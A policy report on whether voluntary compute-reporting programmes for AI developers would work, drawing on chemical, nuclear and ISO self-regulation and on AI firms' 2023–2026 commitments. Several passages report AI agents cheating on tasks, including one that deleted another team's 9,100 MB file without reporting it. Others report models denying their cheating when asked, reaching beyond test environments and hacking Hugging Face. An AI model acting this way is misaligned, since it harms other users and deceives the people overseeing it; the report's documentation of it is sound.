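Supporters expect such reports to influence sales, and an executive at the software company Salesforce argues in *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage* (Goldman, 2026) that they can. Salesforce sells AI agents to businesses and was one of the first companies to report, so it knows its customers but also has an interest in persuading them that its report matters.

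Bogen and colleagues think the reports could help business customers compare suppliers, but they did not measure whether any customer had chosen differently because of one. Limited awareness of the framework gives some reason for doubt. In their survey of 110 people in the AI field, about half had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail. Respondents were recruited through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, and a typical purchasing manager probably knows less. The researchers also found that organisations that deploy or use AI remain largely unfamiliar with the framework, which limits its influence on their choice of supplier.

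They recommend that governments and large deployers count a meaningful report in a company's favour when awarding contracts. Researchers could then measure the effect by comparing how often listed and unlisted suppliers won similar contracts before and after the change. Without such a study, the $5 million benefit in the worked example remains an assumption. The evidence on customers in the previous section comes from other industries.

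### Comparison with direct tests

Customers can increasingly get evidence about products without relying on membership. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One test measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. The table shows results for seven of the 20 models.

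| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all filed Hiroshima reports in the first round, yet their models range from 0.8% to 62.8%. Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%. A buyer who relied on the listing could not have told these models apart. Any programme that admits whole companies has this weakness, however strict its checks, because one developer may sell both a well-behaved model and a badly behaved one.

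The test is also harder to fake than a questionnaire. Gray Swan keeps its questions private so that they do not end up in developers' training data. A July 2026 test by Britain's AI Security Institute shows why observing behaviour directly is useful. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models tested cheated on cybersecurity tasks and that most would not admit it when asked.

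Direct tests also have weaknesses. Their margins of error are wide. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, but Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences between models may be due to chance. Rankings also vary with what is tested. Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. A buyer whose agents read emails from strangers might reasonably care more about that result than about cheating. Gray Swan funds its own public tests and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

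Most customers will find a relevant test of the product they intend to buy more useful than the developer's membership of a compute programme. Regulators cannot rely on tests in the same way, because nobody can test a model before it exists. Officials cannot use a released model's test score to find out how large the developer's next training run will be, when it will start or where the chips are. They could get this information from a training run report a month before the run begins.

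## What happened when other industries tried voluntary programmes?

The American chemical industry offers the best test of whether a weak programme attracts the companies that most need the good reputation membership brings. Since 1987, US factories that handle large amounts of toxic chemicals have had to report their releases to the EPA's public Toxics Release Inventory. Researchers can use these mandatory reports to compare companies that joined a voluntary programme with those that stayed out.

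### Responsible Care

The chemical industry's main trade association created Responsible Care in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. During the 1980s, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry had fallen from 30% to 14%. Most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so a company with a good record could do little by itself to win back their trust.

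The US Chemical Manufacturers Association required every member to take part in its Responsible Care programme. According to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), members accepted ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices, but they set their own targets. The pollution code asked for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much, so a company could in theory comply by using less paper in its offices. Chief executives signed a self-assessment every year, but no outsider had to check it. The association had never expelled a member for falling short.

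King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with an estimate of what was normal for its size and products.

Companies whose plants were dirty by this measure were more likely to be members. So were large companies, those with well-known names and those that made mainly chemicals, all of which had a lot to lose from the industry's bad reputation. Many founding members already belonged to the association when the programme began, so their membership does not show that they were trying to hide anything. But the companies that joined between 1991 and 1996 were also dirtier than those that stayed out, which fits adverse selection better.

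Members then improved more slowly than non-members. After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by less than 2. King and Lenox suggest the programme may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it. In a stricter analysis, which relied on companies that joined or left during the period, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The data therefore show no sign that membership reduced pollution, and only weak evidence that it made things worse.

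The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the same period, so the association could truthfully report great progress by its members. The choice of comparison still matters. The association, now called the American Chemistry Council, advertises a worker safety rate among Responsible Care companies five times better than in US manufacturing as a whole. It also says that injury rates across chemical manufacturing are far below those in other manufacturing, so chemical companies outside the programme might compare almost as well with manufacturing as a whole.

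A later analysis, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), was less favourable still. It covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the difference amounts to roughly four years of progress. An earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, found an increase in only some of its calculations, so the exact figure is less dependable than the finding that members did not improve faster.

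### Fewer accidents

Responsible Care seems to have prevented accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that membership reduced accidents by 2.99 a year per 100 plants, or 69.3%. A second method gave a reduction of only 0.66 per 100 plants, or about 15% if the starting rate was the same. Even the smaller estimate implies savings of $180 million a year.

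The results for accidents and pollution may differ because a serious accident makes the news and hurts the whole industry, while routine emissions attract little attention. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that one chemical company's accident did more harm to others after a major crisis in the industry, and less after the industry set up its self-regulatory body. Members wanted to protect their shared reputation, and preventing accidents did more for it than gradually reducing emissions.

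In 2005, the association began requiring its members to get outside certification. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 facilities from 1996 to 2010. They compared the change in accidents at members' facilities after the requirement began with the change at other facilities over the same years, and found no statistically significant effect on the frequency or severity of accidents. Accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

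The auditors may also have been checking the wrong things. For example, under an earlier, optional scheme, they confirmed that a company had a written plan for chemical spills in transit but did not evaluate whether the plan worked. An auditor of a compute programme could make the same mistake by confirming that a developer has a procedure for counting its compute without checking any of the totals.

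### Programmes that expel members

*The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) summarises a comparison by Lenox and Jennifer Nash of four trade associations' programmes, using data on more than 4,000 American companies in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. Dirtier companies tended to join at least one of the programmes, while cleaner companies tended to join another. The programmes that avoided this adverse selection had a history of expelling members that broke the rules. Lenox presents expulsion as a likely but unproven explanation, and four programmes are too few to rule out others.

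According to Lenox, antitrust law prevents an association from organising a boycott of companies outside its programme or raising their prices, so the most it can do is expel a member. Adverse selection can also drive away good companies. Because Responsible Care's members were dirtier than average, a small, clean company might have damaged its reputation by joining. A company that stays out of a weak programme is therefore not necessarily careless.

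Chemical distributors have a stricter programme, the Responsible Distribution Process. The table compares it with Responsible Care as both were in about 2000, using details from Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice*.

| | Responsible Care | Responsible Distribution Process |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Chemical manufacturers | Chemical distributors |
| Outside check | Optional; about half of members had had one | Compulsory every three years |
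| Who checks | A consultant, with industry managers and at least one local resident | An independent auditing company |
| Expulsions | None, according to the association | Three companies in 1995 and at least nine more after 1998, for refusing checks |
| Who receives the results | The company, which decides whether to share them | The company, which usually keeps them private |

Trade associations depend on their members' fees and are normally reluctant to expel anyone. The chemical distributors accepted strict rules because their suppliers had already been inspecting them. Responsible Care required manufacturers to check how distributors handled their products, and each manufacturer did so in its own way. A single independent audit saved distributors from repeated inspections, and a distributor that failed it could lose its suppliers. Eighteen manufacturers wanted more than the audit's check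 of written procedures, so they paid for additional inspections of how distributors actually handled particularly hazardous chemicals.

Nash concludes that such programmes may work best when large, well-known companies impose them on their trading partners. Nvidia's plan to make cloud companies outside the US install its Fleet Intelligence software follows the same pattern. But the evidence for the distributors' programme is only that its rules were strict. Nobody had yet measured whether it reduced pollution or accidents.

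### ISO 14001 and outside audits

Ford and General Motors announced in 1999 that they would require their direct suppliers to be certified to ISO 14001, the environmental management standard. To meet the standard, a site reviews its environmental practices, assigns responsibility for them and plans how to correct problems. A company may declare that it meets the standard without any outside check, but certification requires an outside audit and annual renewal. Setting up the system and having it audited costs from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per site.

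Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, compared 151 certified American plants with 3,558 others. Regulators listed the certified plants as breaking air pollution rules in an average of 11.4% of months in 2000 and 2001, compared with 12.5% for the rest, a difference of about four days a year. After adjusting for the kinds of plant that sought certification, Potoski and Prakash estimated the effect at about 7 percentage points, or 25 days a year.

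The adjusted figure is much larger because, according to Potoski and Prakash's statistical model, the certified plants would have broken the rules more often than average without certification. Most of the estimated benefit therefore depends on the model being right. The margin of error is also wide, from about 1 to 14 percentage points. They had no data on which other voluntary programmes the plants had joined, so those may account for some of the benefit. *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, a later book by Prakash and Potoski, reports that certified sites also polluted less on average.

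Plants that had broken the rules about half the time in the mid-1990s were nearly twice as likely to seek certification as those that had always or never broken them. The audits may have deterred the worst offenders, or those plants may have cared little about their reputation. The estimated benefit was slightly smaller, at 6.5 points, for plants with perfect past records. This is some reason to admit companies with room to improve, although the difference is well within the margin of error.

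Potoski and Prakash think ISO 14001's management system helped companies that were breaking rules out of ignorance, while its audits discouraged deliberate violations. They do not claim that the standard would work as well if the law were weaker. Certified companies had to follow detailed air pollution rules, and inspectors might visit them. An AI developer in the United States has no federal duty to report its compute, so an auditor could only compare its conduct with the programme's own rules.

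### The dispute over 33/50

The EPA's 33/50 programme asked companies to cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by the end of 1992 and by 50% by 1995. The programme began in 1991 but measured progress from 1988, so cuts that companies had made before it started counted towards the target. Few companies in any industry signed up, but Resources' *A voluntary approach to environmental regulation* points out that those that did were responsible for a large share of toxic emissions.

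The economists Madhu Khanna and Lisa Damon found in 1999 that the programme had led participants to cut their releases significantly. *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?* (Vidovic and Khanna, 2007) examined companies in 19 industry groups that the EPA had invited in 1991, and concluded instead that the fall in emissions up to 1995 was part of a trend independent of the programme. Innes and Sam explain that the programme's apparent effect disappears once researchers allow for changes that would have happened anyway. Vidovic and Khanna also found that the programme may have attracted some of the most polluting companies.

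Researchers disagree partly because they define participants differently. Earlier studies treated participation as a decision by the whole company, whereas Bi and Khanna (2012) used records of which facilities took part. Researchers have also studied what participants did instead of how much they emitted. *Inducing pollution prevention adoption* reports that participating facilities were 38% more likely than others to adopt practices that prevent pollution.

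Not all of these changes lasted. *How Voluntary Environmental Programs Reduce Pollution*, which covers about 12,000 plants, found that participants did more to avoid creating waste and to recycle or treat it while the programme ran. After 1995, they stayed ahead only in recycling, recovery and treatment, with a shift towards treatment. Treatment equipment stays in place once a company has bought it, while avoiding waste may need managers' continuing attention. By analogy, after a reporting programme ended, AI developers might keep the software they had installed to record compute but stop preparing forecasts for the operator.

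### Why the effect of joining is hard to measure

The arguments about Responsible Care, ISO 14001 and 33/50 all arise because companies choose whether to join, and their reasons may also affect how they behave afterwards. If a programme's members cut their emissions by 40% and non-members cut theirs by 30%, the programme appears to have added 10 percentage points. But it added only 2 points if the members had already ordered cleaner equipment and would have managed 38% anyway, and 20 points if they had old plants and would otherwise have managed only 20%.

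Researchers can compare each company with its own earlier record, but this works only if enough companies join or leave during the period studied. They can also match members with similar non-members, but this doesn't account for unmeasured differences, such as how much managers care about safety.

Another method is to find something that makes a company more likely to join a programme but does not directly affect the outcome. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger give the example of Dow Chemical facing political pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey. The pressure might make Dow more willing to join Responsible Care, which would also cover its plant in Louisiana. But it would not directly reduce pollution in Louisiana, so any change there is more likely to be due to the programme. The method fails if Dow also copies the New Jersey improvements at the Louisiana plant.

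All of these methods need many companies and reliable data on both members and non-members. A compute programme for half a dozen leading developers would have neither. If all of them joined at once, researchers would have no non-members to compare them with.

### The nuclear industry's institute

American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, and it is often seen as the most successful case of self-regulation. Its inspection teams include staff from other operators, who know what a well-run plant looks like. The industry's mutual insurer also considers INPO's assessments, so a poor one can cost an operator money.

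The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about the institute *Hostages of Each Other*, because a serious accident at one plant could turn the public and regulators against all of them. This gave each operator a selfish reason to care how the others ran their reactors. According to King and Lenox, Rees considered the institute highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents, and pointed to differences from Responsible Care: fewer companies were involved, regulation limited the competition between them, and the government's safety regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", was ready to step in.

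The institute used that threat sparingly. King and Lenox record two occasions when it passed its own assessment to the commission, which then carried out an inspection and, in one case, ordered a shutdown. An operator that ignored its peers therefore risked losing a power station's income, a far heavier penalty than expulsion from a trade association.

The evidence that INPO itself made plants safer is nevertheless weaker than INPO's reputation suggests. All the operators belonged to it, so researchers cannot compare members with non-members, as King and Lenox did for chemicals. Government regulation also changed after Three Mile Island, and would probably have improved safety somewhat without INPO. Rees's book gives good reasons to think that peer inspection helped, but does not estimate how much.

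### What AI compute has in common with the stronger cases

Effective programmes discipline their members with pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, according to the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*. They also evaluate members clearly and impartially, often through a third party, and give them a forum for negotiating new rules as circumstances change. A compute programme would need such a forum more than most because its thresholds go out of date quickly. The table lists the conditions that seem to have helped in other industries and whether they hold for AI compute.

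| Condition | Evidence from other industries | Does AI compute share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Real penalties for members | Programmes that expelled members avoided attracting polluters | It could, if the operator were willing to expel a famous developer |
| Outside checks | Favourable for ISO 14001; no measurable effect on accidents for Responsible Care | Partly; auditors could check records, but proof from the chips is still limited |
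| Pressure from business partners | Manufacturers pushed chemical distributors into strict audits | Partly; it is weaker for developers that own their chips |
| A regulator in the background | The nuclear commission could close a plant | In the EU, but hardly at US federal level |
| Shared damage from an accident | Strong in nuclear power and, after Bhopal, in chemicals | Probably, since one disaster could bring new rules for every developer |
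| Few members and limited competition | Both true of nuclear power | Few leading developers, but intense competition |

AI has few leading developers, which makes it look more like nuclear power than the chemical industry. But nuclear operators could share safety improvements without losing customers to each other, whereas AI developers sell rival products and guard their methods. INPO's practice of sending one company's staff to inspect another would therefore be hard to copy, and could raise antitrust problems. A compute programme would have to rely more on independent auditors, and the evidence on them from other industries is mixed.

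King and Lenox argue that penalties work best when imposed by "informed outsiders", who have no stake in the result and know enough to judge it. They could act as informed outsiders themselves only because the law required thousands of chemical plants to publish their emissions. AI developers have no comparable public record of their compute. An operator could partly make up for this by asking each company for a year or two of past compute figures when it joins, and by commissioning outside estimates for companies that stay out. Otherwise, nobody could tell later whether the programme had changed anything.

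## Have AI companies kept their voluntary promises?

AI companies have kept some of their voluntary promises and not others, and outsiders often cannot tell which. Since 2023 the leading developers have made several rounds of promises to governments. Almost all are general safety pledges that do not concern compute, so the companies' record on them is only indirect evidence of what they would do in a compute programme.

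### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies followed in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to test their models for dangers, share information about risks and protect model weights from theft. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues took effect. President Trump did not undo the commitments when he revoked Biden's executive order on AI.

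The July commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful than "the current industry frontier". On one reading, this threshold rose as the leading models improved, so these commitments would never have applied to a developer that stayed slightly behind the leader. For the companies that signed in September, the White House changed the threshold to each company's own most advanced model.

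Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text of the eight commitments. For example, the commitment on risks to society became four indicators: whether a company empowers its trust and safety team, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. To earn the first point, a company had to name such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or real authority.

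A company received a point only if its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Leaks and press reports did not count. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6% and settled the rest by discussing them with colleagues.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best, with 25 of the 30 points (83.3%), and Apple did worst, with four (13.3%). The July 2023 signatories averaged 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for those that signed in September. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4%, and the other ten companies 40.7%.

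These two comparisons cover mostly the same companies. All six Forum members signed in July, and the only other July signatory, Inflection, scored 36.7%. Forum membership also helped companies earn the point for belonging to a body that shares information on risks, but that was only one of 30 points and explains little of the 34-percentage-point gap. A more likely explanation is that the companies that joined the Forum and signed first already had businesses that fitted the commitments. Several of the others hardly develop models of their own, so a promise to guard model weights made little sense for them. As with the chemical industry, the difference between members and non-members does not show what membership achieved.

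### Which promises companies kept

Scores varied as much between promises as between companies. The table shows the averages for all 16.

| Promise | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Label AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Publish reports on models' abilities, limits and safety | 7 | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Share information with companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
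| Test models for dangers | 3 | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |

The last row has two figures because Wang and colleagues give Palantir, a data analysis company, full marks for protecting model weights in one part of the paper and zero in another. This promise ranks last with either figure. Companies may have good reasons to keep details of their security private, but each of the three indicators was met by at least one company, so some disclosure is possible.

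The high score for labelling is misleading because half of the companies did not make audio or image models and received most of the points automatically. The eight that did make them averaged 83.9%, still higher than the average for any other promise.

Of the eight promises, information sharing is the closest to what a compute programme would ask for. All 16 companies earned the point for joining a forum, because all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for giving the government non-public information. Both had signed agreements that let the institute examine their models directly. Other companies may have shared such information without outsiders knowing.

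The study measures what companies disclosed publicly, not what they did. Only the promise on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A company that privately briefed officials every month would have scored zero for sharing information with government. The low scores show that companies had not demonstrated that they were keeping their promises, but do not show that they had broken them.

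High scores are also hard to interpret. Every company reported what its models could do, but this helps sell the models, so companies would probably have done it without any promise. Some of the wording was so vague that almost any effort qualified. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

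Companies judged themselves more generously. Meta counted publishing material about its models as information sharing, although the public could already read it. Salesforce cited its rewards for people who find security flaws, but did not say whether the rewards covered its AI systems. More usefully, Anthropic kept a web page listing its commitments and what it had done about each one.

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what would count as keeping them, and that companies publish a report after, say, six months. A compute programme could meet the first recommendation more easily than most safety pledges, because a company either files a training run report a month before training starts or it doesn't. Nobody can say exactly when a company has done enough to "advance privacy".

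### The safety frameworks promised at Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks for managing severe risks from their most advanced models. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, as well as companies from China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. According to *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, by the law firm Freshfields, each company had to define the level at which a risk became intolerable and explain how it would stay below that level. It would not develop or deploy a model if its safeguards could not keep the risk below that level. The companies were to publish details before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

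This promise had a deadline and a visible product, so outsiders could check it more easily than the White House commitments. On 19 February 2025, just after the Paris summit, The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, reported that most of the sixteen companies had not fully met it, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI.

Four more companies joined after Seoul, bringing the total to twenty, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. METR counted twelve companies with published policies, so at least eight signatories had none. All five leading developers in this report's first table are on METR's list of published policies, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The companies without policies use less compute, so the gap is less serious than it looks from the count.

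A few of the companies already had the kind of policy they promised at Seoul, since developers had begun publishing them in September 2023, eight months before the summit. The summit probably had more effect on companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, whose frameworks came later.

Companies have also published frameworks that fall well short of good risk management practice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Schaffelder, Campos and Papadatos, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks and organises responsibility for them, and they draw on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%.

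This is a demanding standard, and Schaffelder and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But a company that adopted the best practice already in use at any of its competitors would score 54%, three times the median. Much of the shortfall therefore can't be explained by a lack of known methods. Schaffelder and colleagues also found many commitments too vague for outsiders to predict what a company would do, or to tell later whether it had kept its word.

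Anthropic's results show the difference between keeping a promise and making a strong one. It scored 80.0% in the White House study, which measured how far the company could show that it had done what it promised. It scored 34% in this study, which measured how much the company promised in its framework compared with good practice elsewhere. Members of a compute programme with undemanding rules could likewise comply perfectly while telling outsiders little.

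### Anthropic withdraws a promise to pause

A company can drop even a clear voluntary promise whenever it wants. Anthropic's original safety policy committed the company to holding back more capable models until it had safeguards to match their dangers, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic removed this unilateral commitment in February 2026.

Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace of development, and the world might end up less safe. It still thought the whole industry should adopt strict safeguards. Critics replied that the promise had been meant to hold despite competition. A promise to pause has no effect until pausing becomes expensive, so outsiders can place little reliance on one that a company drops at that point.

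Both arguments have some force. The free-rider problem is real, and Anthropic changed its policy openly instead of ignoring it. But outsiders who had trusted the old policy because withdrawing it would hurt the company now know that the company was willing to accept that harm. The Seoul commitments have a similar weakness, because each company sets its own thresholds for intolerable risk and can therefore move them.

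Companies sometimes hold back without having promised to. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Sam Altman said the next day that pacing OpenAI's progress sometimes meant not training a model.

Members of a compute programme would be less tempted to withdraw if they only had to file reports. Reporting is little more of a burden when competitors stay out, but a developer that pauses while others continue could lose the lead. If the programme also limited the size of training runs, its members would face the same pressure as Anthropic did.

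### Who stayed out of the EU AI Pact

The European Commission created the AI Pact to encourage companies to prepare for the EU's AI Act before its duties took effect. More than 100 companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed voluntary pledges in September 2024. All of them made three core pledges, none of which concerned compute: to adopt a strategy for governing their use of AI, to identify systems that the Act might classify as high-risk, and to teach their staff about AI.

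Apple and Meta did not sign the Pact at its launch. Meta said it was concentrating on complying with the Act itself. A customer could not have inferred much from their absence, because Meta had scored 66.7% on the White House commitments and Apple 13.3%. Both companies were still bound by the Act. A voluntary compute programme in the United States would have no such law behind it, and a large developer that stayed out would be missing from the records.

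### The White House accord of September 2026

The newest promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six company leaders signed on 29 September 2026. Some reports call it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Jensen Huang signed for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Sundar Pichai for Google. Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is now part of SpaceX, also signed.

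Zuckerberg was the main author of the accord, as Stan (2026) reports in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. The idea came from a conversation with Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, at a state dinner the week before. Zuckerberg circulated a draft before the companies met Trump, and Huang helped to gather support. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House lunch where the others agreed to the accord, but their companies did not sign.

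The table shows how the signatories compare with those of the earlier promises.

| Company | 2023 White House commitments: score | Among the first sixteen at Seoul? | Signed the 2026 accord? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | 80.0% | Yes | Yes |
| Google | 76.7% | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | 73.3% | Yes | No |
| Amazon | 66.7% | Yes | No |
| Meta | 66.7% | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia | 50.0% | No | Yes |
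| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Did not sign | Yes | Yes |

All five leading developers have signed the accord. Of the five companies that own most of the world's AI compute, Google and Meta have signed, but Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle have not. A compute programme with the same members would have the developers' reports but not the billing records of the main companies that rent chips to OpenAI and Anthropic.

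### Four layers of control

The accord is short, at under 400 words according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). Companies that train and deploy the most advanced models agree to set up four layers of controls:

- **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. This covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems in unintended ways.
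- **An internal team.** Its staff make sure that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
- **An external auditor or evaluator.** An independent organisation assesses whether the controls are working.
- **A board committee.** Independent directors oversee the work and receive reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, and under the text the measures could later become law. The first layer reflects recent events, as Mascellino notes that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

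The accord contains no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes it as a stopgap, since Trump opposes federal legislation and Congress has been unable to agree on any.

Rugaber and colleagues point out that some of the measures were already in place or covered by earlier promises. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, saw the accord as an attempt to balance regulation with the freedom to innovate. Robin Jia, also at the university, doubted that the government should rely so heavily on self-policing after the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on the internet and society, thought that only legal liability, regulation and less of a race between developers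 would reduce the risks.

Internal controls have a weakness that the second layer may not fix, which is that an internal team may lack the power to make executives act on the problems it finds. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before its models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The external auditor and the board committee should help, and both provisions are more specific than anything in the 2023 commitments.

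### The deadlines for December and January

The accord originally had no timetable. Officials and the six companies agreed on one at a meeting on 3 December 2026 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, The Jerusalem Post). The table gives the dates.

| What each company agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to check that models are safe | 31 December 2026 |
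| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for its internal controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Bring those controls up to a minimum standard of its own | 31 January 2027 |
| Aim to have independent directors meet and review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The dates let outsiders partly check the promise, since each company should have hired an auditor by January. But the commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The companies also say only that they "aim" to hold the board meetings. Each company hires its own auditor, so the concern about lenient certifiers in Ball's proposal applies here too.

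A government task force, the Super Intelligence Force, oversees the work. It adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. The period ends on 12 February 2027, less than two weeks after the last deadline. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting. Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification of incidents, and one of them, the defence undersecretary Emil Michael, is building a system for reporting breaches, hacks and similar problems.

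None of the accord's four layers concerns compute. Companies do not have to disclose how many chips they use or the size or location of their training runs, and the planned reporting system is for incidents. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes passages about monitoring models during training, but these refer to the models' abilities and behaviour.

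The accord could still make a compute programme easier to start. If the companies meet their deadlines, each will have an external auditor and a board committee that receives the auditor's reports. A programme operator could ask the same auditor to compare a training run report with the company's invoices and job logs. Developers could also use the regular meetings on standards to agree on how to count compute, though they would need to avoid discussing future training plans with competitors.

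### What developers disclose about compute today

None of the promises described here required developers to publish their training compute, and most developers say little about it voluntarily. The best regular evidence is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers score developers on 100 indicators covering the resources behind a model, the model itself and its use. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the two averages are not strictly comparable because the researchers changed some indicators and added companies. The researchers found developers most secretive about training data, training compute and what happens after a model's release.

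Exceptions include Meta, which published the training compute of its largest Llama 3 model in 2024, and OpenAI, which has released figures for its total electrical capacity. These disclosures are not a substitute for regular reports, because Meta's figure leaves out how it used its other chips and OpenAI's figures do not show the size of any training run.

Under the White House commitments, all 16 companies told the public what their models could do, because customers want to know, whereas training compute interests mainly their competitors. Developers might be more willing to give their compute figures to an operator that kept them confidential, but then no outside researcher could check compliance as Wang and colleagues did. The operator could reduce this problem by publishing the date each member filed its reports and whether an auditor had checked them, without the compute figures.

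## What can a law do that a voluntary programme cannot?

The operator of a voluntary programme can promise to keep compute figures confidential, but it cannot make developers supply them. A law can apply to every large developer and let officials demand records and punish companies that refuse or lie. Few laws do all of this for compute. No US state law on advanced AI appears to require developers to report a compute figure, and the one federal scheme that covered compute lasted less than 15 months.

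| | Voluntary programme | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Companies that choose to join | Every company that meets the legal definition |
| Information | What members have agreed to report | Can include subpoenas, inspections and sworn testimony |
| Penalties | Loss of membership and reputation | Fines, and sometimes a ban on operating |
| Durability | Until members leave | Until a legislature, court or president ends it |
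| Speed | Weeks or months | Often years, but an executive order can be fast |
| Revision | The operator changes its rules | Often needs a new law or a formal rule change |

### The developer that stays out

If four of the five leading developers joined a programme, it would not cover between 10% and 28% of the five companies' compute, depending on which one stayed out, according to the Epoch AI estimates given earlier. Officials who read the four members' forecasts would not know whether they included next year's largest training run.

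The fifth company saves the cost of reporting and keeps its plans secret. It is also a free rider, because it shares in any benefit that the operator cannot reserve for members, such as greater public trust in AI companies. Its advantage would be larger if the programme restricted what members do. For example, if members had to delay each new model's release by a month for outside tests, the fifth company could use that month to win their customers.

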